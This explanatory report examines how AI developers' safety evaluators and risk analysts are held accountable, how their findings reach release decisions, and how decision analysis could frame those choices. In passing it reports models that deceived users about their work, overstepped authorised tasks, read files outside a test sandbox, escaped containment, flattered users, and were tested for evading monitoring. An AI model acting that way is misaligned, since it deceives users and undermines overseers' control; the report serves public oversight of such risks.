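# Public accountability of safety evaluators and risk analysts who work for AI developers

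## Who are these evaluators and analysts, and what would accountability mean?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train advanced models and test each new one for danger before they sell it. Safety evaluators run the tests to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. Risk analysts work out what the results imply for the deployment decision, which is whether to release the model to customers or use it inside the company, and under which safeguards.

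Many safety evaluators and risk analysts work for the company whose product they judge. If they get it wrong, outsiders carry much of the risk, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the people affected have little ability to scrutinise or contest it. This raises the question of whom the evaluators and analysts answer to.

The public sees their work mostly through documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what results require safeguards and who decides. One example is Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model release. In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about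 misbehaving models on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) and that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong (claim 7).

### One release, two jobs

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair contains both kinds of work, and the difference between them is easy to see in the biology tests.

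In-house evaluators, the employees who test models, scored Mythos 5.1 at 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for a notable result. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, the model had to produce DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic also had specialists work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and one chemist gave it a 0.

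Those numbers need interpretation, and risk analysis is the work of weighing such mixed evidence and deciding what follows from it. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to invent new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 may cross the lower threshold and applied the matching safeguards. It judged that the model does not cross the higher one, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take an expert to catch, but acknowledged some uncertainty. Anthropic concedes in its framework that it cannot yet specify in much detail which test results would settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

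Analysts sometimes decide how to calculate the score itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI chose this more cautious interpretation. An analyst who preferred the raw score would have reported that the model was below the warning line.

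### Four positions

Safety evaluators and risk analysts can work from several positions, and their accountability depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and who controls what the public reads.

| Position | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hired consultant | The developer, through a contract | The consultant's firm; the developer can end the contract | Usually the developer, on terms that seldom become public |
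| Outside assessor | The assessor's own organisation, sometimes out of developers' fees | That organisation; the developer can withdraw access | The assessor, within terms agreed with the developer |
| Government tester | The taxpayer | The government | The government for its own reports, the developer for its system card |

Employees do most of it. Anthropic ran the majority of its tests on the September model in-house.

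The same system card names several firms that might count as consultants. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with the consulting firm Deloitte and two specialist organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. It also worked with Frontier Design Group on an exercise in which five biologists had 16 hours, the model and an expert in using it to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered pathogen. Anthropic describes these firms as partners, so calling them consultants involves some inference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, describes a kind of outside work that mainly adds expertise or staff for busy periods and is less about checking a developer's safety claims. Much of what these firms did seems to fit that description.

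METR, a nonprofit research group, is an outside assessor. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines one part of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic supplied unpublished material for the review, and METR published the result on its own site. Some outside assessors are less independent of the developer than METR was in this case. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, outside evaluations typically happen because a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them, and the developer sets the terms in both cases.

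The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, examined GPT-6 Astra before release to see how easily the model could escape monitoring. It found that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could do competition mathematics that the institute estimated at 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier model. OpenAI published the findings in its own system card, along with the institute's caveats. A single release can involve several kinds of tester. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the institute, Frontier Design and METR as testers of the model that Anthropic released in November.

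### Who does the analysis?

It is fairly easy to find out who runs tests, but much harder to find out who turns the results into advice. It is harder still to find anyone who gives decision-analytic advice, which compares the options by their likely outcomes.

Job descriptions help a little in showing who these people are. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on the most extreme risks, has advertised for research engineers to own the scientific validity of its capability tests, which is an evaluator's job. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a role closer to a risk analyst's. The threat modeler forecasts risks, works with the biology and cybersecurity leads to "size the remaining risk" once safeguards are in place, and explains to colleagues why and when expensive precautions are worth it. OpenAI has also sought a data scientist for the team who can go beyond running tests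 and turn findings into product and policy changes. The head of preparedness has the most explicit link to deployment decisions. Business Today (2025) reported that the person in this role would guide the interpretation of results so that they directly inform launch decisions.

None of this is quite decision analysis in the strict sense. OpenAI asks its threat modeler for forecasts and rationales, but not for a comparison of releasing now, releasing to fewer people and waiting, with probabilities for each. Anthropic comes closer, at least in writing, because it promises in its framework that risk reports will give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. Somebody at Anthropic has to do that weighing, but the framework doesn't indicate how many people do it or what training they have.

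Credits in safety documents don't reliably show who made the judgements in them. The contents pages of Anthropic's September system card list no section for authors, and Anthropic attributes the judgements in the card to an unnamed "we". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on test results and "expert assessments", it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework for cyberattacks. It did not say who the experts were or whether they worked for OpenAI, and it listed the post's author as "OpenAI". Contracts would clarify some of this, but Brundage and colleagues found that the public can rarely see the terms on which developers give outsiders access to unpublished information.

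There is one small sign of a consultant doing analysis. Frontier Design Group concluded from the crop exercise that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise, and Anthropic publicly wrote that it shared this interpretation. This was advice on what a result meant, which is much less than a recommendation to release the model.

"Risk analyst" is best understood as a function rather than a profession. Threat modelers, team heads, policy writers and occasionally outside firms all seem to do parts of the work. The public record does not show a profession with a shared title, qualification or code of conduct, so it would be a mistake to reason as if there were one to regulate.

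### What accountability consists of

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition is close to one by the political scientist Mark Bovens that scholars of public administration often use. Applying it requires specifying who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

What accountability means depends most on whom the evaluator or analyst answers to. An employee answers to a manager, who can ask anything and can promote or dismiss them, but who may also have a launch date to meet. A board is further removed from the product. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has had the right to receive regular briefings, request outside review of a risk report, and approve the company's choice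 of reviewers. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties under a statute, but it usually deals with the company, so an analyst whose reasoning was careless would face consequences only if the employer passed them on.

Accountability to the public is currently the weakest of these relations. Anyone can criticise a published explanation, but no outsider can require a reply. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not brought it to the threshold in its framework that applies when AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the best estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could confidently place it below 2. (He also used METR's estimate of about 1.9, which was for a different internal model that he considered reasonably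 close.) The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to Mowshowitz, it still had not accepted that current models met it. The filing was written for investors, and a reader who disagreed with the original judgement had no forum in which to pursue the objection.

The same dispute helps clarify what each person is accountable for. An adviser is responsible for the analysis, which includes running sound tests, drawing valid inferences, and stating the uncertainty where the reader will see it. The executive is responsible for the decision, including how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. Reporting the speed-up as 1.88 without the interval would have been the analyst's failure, but if the executive saw the interval and chose to treat the threshold as uncrossed, the executive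 is accountable for that choice.

In practice, advising and deciding overlap. An analyst who concludes that a result "may" cross a threshold has already taken a view on which error would be worse. And according to OpenAI, its Preparedness team both tracks what the models can do and maintains the framework that sets the targets for safeguards, so the advisers there help shape the rule as well as the finding. Neither executives nor analysts should be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to the other. If an executive says "the safety team approved it" and an analyst says "I only gave advice", nobody may end up answerable. Outsiders can distinguish the analyst's role from the executive's only if the advice survives as a document separate from the decision.

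### The conflict of interest, and the case for insiders

The threat modeler's post at OpenAI pays a salary of $325,000 plus equity, and Fortune (2025) reported $555,000 plus equity for the head of preparedness. Delaying or restricting a release can reduce the value of that equity, so a person in either job who gives unwelcome advice may lose money as well as risk losing the job. Outside assessors apparently hold no such equity, but they need the developer to give them access again next time. Brundage and colleagues compare the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework".

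A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that the work is bad. Equity also gives its holder some reason to fear a disaster, although the company would bear only part of the harm. Developers do publish unflattering findings. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low", and it disclosed that a testing partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. These disclosures are some evidence of openness, and they would be stronger evidence if outsiders could tell what share of the bad news they represent. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

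The case for leaving the work with insiders rests on knowledge, access and timing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that outsiders can complement internal work but not replace it. The forum speaks for developers, but the argument from timing is hard to dismiss. In August 2026 OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the test results, announced it the next day, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. At that point, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI had only promised to bring in government agencies and safety organisations. A reviewer who started only once the model was finished would have missed the decision about internal use.

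The UK institute was at a disadvantage when it tested the same model, but not because its evaluators were civil servants. It ran short of time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an autonomous agent, and found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting evaluators' access to model details and demanding very fast turnarounds, so developers could share part of the insiders' advantage if they chose. But they can't give evaluators skill just by granting access. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, therefore ask both who is capable of building a given test and who is suitable, and expect the answer to vary from test to test.

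METR's review is some evidence that outsiders can analyze a developer's risks when the developer gives them access to the relevant material. Anthropic had argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR read the report alongside unpublished documents and concluded that it did not adequately support that claim.

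## How do their findings reach the decision to release a model?

METR could publish its view that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but it had no power over what Anthropic did next. Evaluators and analysts inside the companies mostly have no power over release decisions either. They write the assessments, more senior staff review them, and executives or committees of senior staff decide.

### OpenAI

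OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure. Before releasing a new frontier model, staff run a suite of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A model that crosses a danger threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation.

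OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. That is a reasonable request from a company with products to ship, but even before anyone has seen a test result, it tilts the advice slightly towards launching.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* when OpenAI strengthened the committee in 2024. But company leadership briefs the committee on major releases, so the executives whose decision it might delay probably shape much of what it hears.

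It has become less clear who writes the reports. According to Goryachev, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and spread the work among senior staff in other groups. The same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI described its process again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It placed safety reviews between research, internal use and release, and wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations. This sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for judging whether the safeguards for a deployment are good enough.

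### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's current policy, two people make the final decision. In-house experts first assess the risks, draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders too. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

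There is an exception for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, for instance because Anthropic argues that rival models make the world about as dangerous anyway. The research organisation GovAI summarised the rule in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as covering decisions based "partly" on marginal risk, but in the current text a partial role only obliges Anthropic to add an analysis of its competitors. The two people who would otherwise decide alone presumably make the first judgement of how large the role is.

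Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, but it releases models more often than that. When a model launches between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the deployment decision. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it named three bodies that might approve its response when a model reached a warning level: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version has a stricter test for models that reach a "critical capability level". Google can make such a model generally available only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case (a structured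 argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) adequate.

On paper, this gives the reviewers more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because they approve the safety case rather than recommend its approval. But they are not independent of management. Google DeepMind has described the AGI Safety Council as led by Shane Legg, a co-founder, and the Responsibility and Safety Council as co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer. The framework also doesn't specify which council handles which case or what happens if Google's executives disagree with the council.

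| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house staff | In-house experts | In-house staff |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for outside opinions | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; the experts' draft serves as the advice | No separate body in the framework |
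| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The governance body, for models at a critical level |
| Who can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified |
| What the board sees | Briefings from leadership on major releases | The decision, the report and internal feedback, after approval | Not specified |
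| What happens to overruled advice | OpenAI keeps an internal record, with no duty to publish it | Internal feedback goes to the board and trust, with no duty to publish it | Not specified |

The other large developers also leave the decision with senior management. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, rule on a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh its marginal risks, among other things. That requirement makes the recommendation unusually close to decision-analytic advice. xAI said in 2025 that it would make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but this doesn't establish a separate reviewer.

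### Does anyone have a veto?

Under these frameworks, no one whose main job is to test models or interpret the results can veto a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest. The policy names both the officer and the chief executive as approvers and provides no way to settle a disagreement between them, so on a natural reading either could block a release. But the officer is a senior manager. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that the post would go to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who had at least as much at stake in the company's success as any other executive.

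There is a decent argument for keeping evaluators as advisers. The decision to release a model depends on benefits, legal duties and competitors as well as test results, and evaluators have no special knowledge of most of these. It also helps to have one identifiable person to hold responsible for the decision. But the argument depends on someone being able to find out what the evaluators advised.

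This is sometimes possible inside the companies. OpenAI documents the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European Union laws, OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This would preserve the reasons for accepting a risk, but not necessarily the reasons someone gave against accepting it. At Anthropic, an analyst's objection can reach the board as part of the internal feedback, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

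The public gets less information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment decision, but not the advisory group's recommendation or whether leadership rejected it. Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning and conclusions, but not the internal criticism. If an executive overruled an analyst and the company then published a careful justification, readers couldn't tell from the document that anyone had disagreed.

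### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some respects, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described this as a matter of "model laziness", NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model was also more deceptive. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release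 over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit also reported that it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

In the public explanation, Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that Astra had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Jain also told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name them, as The Free Press Journal noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

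Outsiders could verify very little of this. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, but they couldn't check from the coverage how far the scores had fallen or what threshold the model had to meet. System cards come out with releases, so a cancelled model doesn't automatically get one, and in its framework OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments. It's also unclear from Jain's reported remarks whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, or whether anyone in the leadership had wanted to go ahead.

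It is also unclear which rule the model failed. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets none for staying within a task or reporting honestly on it. The closest match is models undermining their own safeguards, which OpenAI lists as an area for further research. So OpenAI seems to have applied a standard beyond those thresholds. It is good if a company asks more of a model than its written rules require, but nobody outside the company can hold it to an unwritten standard the next time.

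The episode is still fairly strong evidence that test results can stop a launch, because OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developers' conference. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons.

OpenAI had alternatives to sell, since it had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, as Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also under heavy scrutiny after two of its models had escaped containment in July and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. Cancelling was therefore cheaper, and launching riskier, than either would normally have been. And no public disagreement between Jain and the executives came to light, so the case says little about what happens when safety staff object and the leadership wants to launch. (David Robinson, who had led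 the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture broken.)

### Releases that went ahead

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness team's safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

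A year later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the same model even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good, and users in a trial liked the update. After the release, OpenAI found that the updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and withdrew the update within days. In its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that launching had been the wrong call.

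The testers in 2025 had only an impression to set against the numbers held by the people who favoured launching. An adviser without a veto is in a weak position in such an argument, even when the adviser is right. The public learned about the compressed testing from anonymous staff, and about the testers' doubts from an explanation that OpenAI published because the update had failed so visibly.

### Changing the rules

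An evaluator's finding has consequences only under rules that the company writes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to these rules, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

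Many of the changes are small, but even a small change can alter what a test result means. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the automated research threshold at issue in the November dispute over the 1.88 estimate. It clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Before the revision, an analyst with the same measurements might have given a different answer.

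Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, although the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures that brought risk down to acceptable levels if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

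Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

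Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument, and the delay lasts until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

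In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argued that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time, and he called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic failed to meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it was in the lead, its experiment in governing itself would have largely failed.

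Anthropic's argument is strongest in the situation it describes, where a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it. By its own account, that situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the commitment. But a promise that the company expected to abandon under pressure was perhaps worth less than it seemed, and the new risk reports require Anthropic to explain itself publicly.

The old policy prescribed a consequence when evaluators and analysts found that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Now such a finding is one input to a judgement in which executives can also weigh the model's benefits and rivals' behaviour.

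OpenAI has a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI has also had to fill in rules late. In its April 2025 framework, it promised to halt further development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework but included its own section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI therefore seems to have published the standard together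 with the model it was meant to govern, which gives a company an incentive to write a standard that its model can pass.

### Decisions about internal use

A model can do damage before any customer sees it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two worrying incidents within a week, both involving internal models that the public never had access to, as Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual guardrails, and developers increasingly use models to write the code for their successors. Yet when a company starts using a model internally, there is no launch date and no customers are asking for a system card.

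OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that only staff can use, if they substantially advance what the company's systems can do. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and one at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower, covering internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

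Anthropic has more detailed disclosure rules. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also review internal deployments made between risk reports and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable. These rules try to deal with the missing launch date, but the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, so the model may have been in use for some time before anyone outside the company hears of it.

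These rules belong to Anthropic's voluntary policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company also created a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research.

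Test results can also change internal decisions, as in a case that OpenAI chose to announce. In August 2026, besides pausing Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, the company stopped two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal.

The public can learn from Jain's reported remarks why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether the company's own staff went on using the model. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users, but that it sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships, which implies a lower bar for internal use.

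## How does a risk analysis become a recommendation?

However strict a company's standard for releasing a model is, someone has to judge how likely the model is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and what it would cost to avoid it. Decision analysis is a method for combining these judgements into advice. Engineers at Stanford and statisticians at Harvard Business School developed it, mostly in the 1960s, for companies and governments that had to make expensive choices with little information.

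### The method

*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) collects the main papers of the Stanford group, including Ronald Howard's 1968 account of the foundations. Howard treats a decision as an irreversible commitment of resources. The analyst lists the options, works out how each could lead to different outcomes, and estimates the probability and value of each outcome. In the simplest version, the analyst then multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results to get each option's expected loss, and recommends the option with the smallest. Howard's full version also adjusts for how much the decision maker dislikes risk.

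The probabilities are the controversial part. Howard treats a probability as a description of what somebody knows, so a coin is fair if the evidence gives no reason to expect heads more than tails. This interpretation lets an analyst assign probabilities to events that happen only once. Howard's example is a space programme that depends on a single launch of a $100 million rocket. A new AI model poses the same difficulty, because its developer can't release it many times to measure how often it causes a disaster.

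Many statisticians disliked the use of judgemental probabilities. Howard Raiffa, who helped develop decision analysis at Harvard, had earlier taught at Columbia, where colleagues opposed these probabilities so strongly that he kept his own views quiet. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls how he and his students later collected such estimates from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated but were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time.

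Raiffa drew the standard problem as a tree with four steps: choose a test, see the result, choose an action, and learn the truth. Choosing a test is thus also a decision, and the analyst can estimate what a test is worth. Howard does this by imagining a clairvoyant who can reveal the answer with certainty, since no real test can be worth more than the clairvoyant's help.

In one of Howard's examples, Joe finds a used car at $100 below the going rate. There is an 80% chance that it needs one $40 repair and a 20% chance that it is a lemon needing $200 of work. If he buys it, he will either gain $60 or lose $100, for an average gain of $28. A stranger offers to tell him, for a fee, whether the car is a lemon. If it isn't, Joe buys it as he would have done anyway, so the information gains him nothing. If it is, he avoids losing $100. The information is therefore worth 20% of $100, or $20.

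Then the dealer offers a guarantee under which even a lemon would leave Joe $40 better off. The stranger's information is now worth $28, because if Joe learns the car is a lemon, he can buy it with the guarantee instead of walking away. A worrying test result is likewise more useful to a developer that can limit a release to vetted customers than to one that considers only launching or not launching.

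### What developers do in practice

Developers mostly use thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on how the company will deploy the model and on "the broader risk landscape".

Staff can apply a threshold quickly, and it is harder to argue with in the week of a launch than a fresh calculation. But whoever set the threshold had to make assumptions, perhaps without noticing, about how much harm a model above it could do and how much it is worth giving up to prevent that harm. If either changes, the right threshold changes too.

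Companies also have rules of thumb for doubtful cases, such as acting as if the worrying answer were true. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This makes sense if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm, and an expected-loss calculation would then favor them over a wide range of probabilities.

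Structured safety arguments, such as Anthropic's eight numbered claims, go further than thresholds. The writer breaks the conclusion that a model is safe enough into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The forum lists mistakes that reviewers look for in these arguments, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, dismissing contrary findings and overestimating how hard the safeguards are for an attacker to get around. When the argument is good, critics can see which claims and assumptions to challenge. But it usually ends in a verdict like "low", which is hard to weigh against a month's delay.

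The job description for OpenAI's threat modeler shows that the work also includes forecasting, but the public sees few forecasts in a form it could later score. Numerical models of the whole risk, from test result to expected harm, are even rarer. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 for its research speed-up came with an uncertainty interval, but it measured how fast the company was working, and somebody still had to decide how dangerous that speed was. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that risk management frameworks around the world are immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks".

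Anyone who recommends releasing an AI model is guessing that the risk is small enough compared with the downsides of waiting, even if they don't give a figure for the risk. Leaving out the figure is reasonable, because nobody has good data on how often an AI model contributes to a catastrophe, and a precise figure can give a guess more authority than it deserves.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company can release a model now or wait until it has better safeguards. Waiting costs $200 million but removes the possibility of a $10 billion harm, which will happen if the company releases now and the model turns out to be dangerous.

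If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing now has an expected loss of *p* × $10 billion. Waiting is right when that loss is more than $200 million, so the threshold for *p* is $200 million ÷ $10 billion, or 2%. The company's analyst starts at 5%, based on experience with earlier models. The expected loss from releasing is then $500 million, so the analyst advises waiting.

Now suppose the company can test the model first. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test catches 40 of the dangerous models and misses 10. It wrongly flags 95 of the safe ones and passes 855. If the model passes, it is one of 865 that do, of which 10 are dangerous, so the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. That is below 2%, so the advice is to release.

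A weaker test with the same rate of false alarms might catch only half of the dangerous models and miss the other 25. Then 880 models would pass, and about 2.8% of those would be dangerous. The advice after a clean result would still be to wait. In both cases the company could truthfully announce that its model had passed.

The two tests also differ in value. Without a test, the company's best choice is to wait, which costs $200 million. With the stronger test, the company would release after a clean result and wait after an alarm, which lowers the expected cost to $127 million. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $73 million for that test. The weaker test is worth nothing, because the company should wait whatever the result.

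So far the analyst has attributed the whole $10 billion of harm to the release. Suppose that 60% of it would happen anyway, because people who wanted to misuse the model could use a rival's. The release then adds only $4 billion of harm, and the threshold rises to 5%. The 2.8% risk that remains after a clean result from the weaker test is now below the threshold, so the advice changes from waiting to releasing, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

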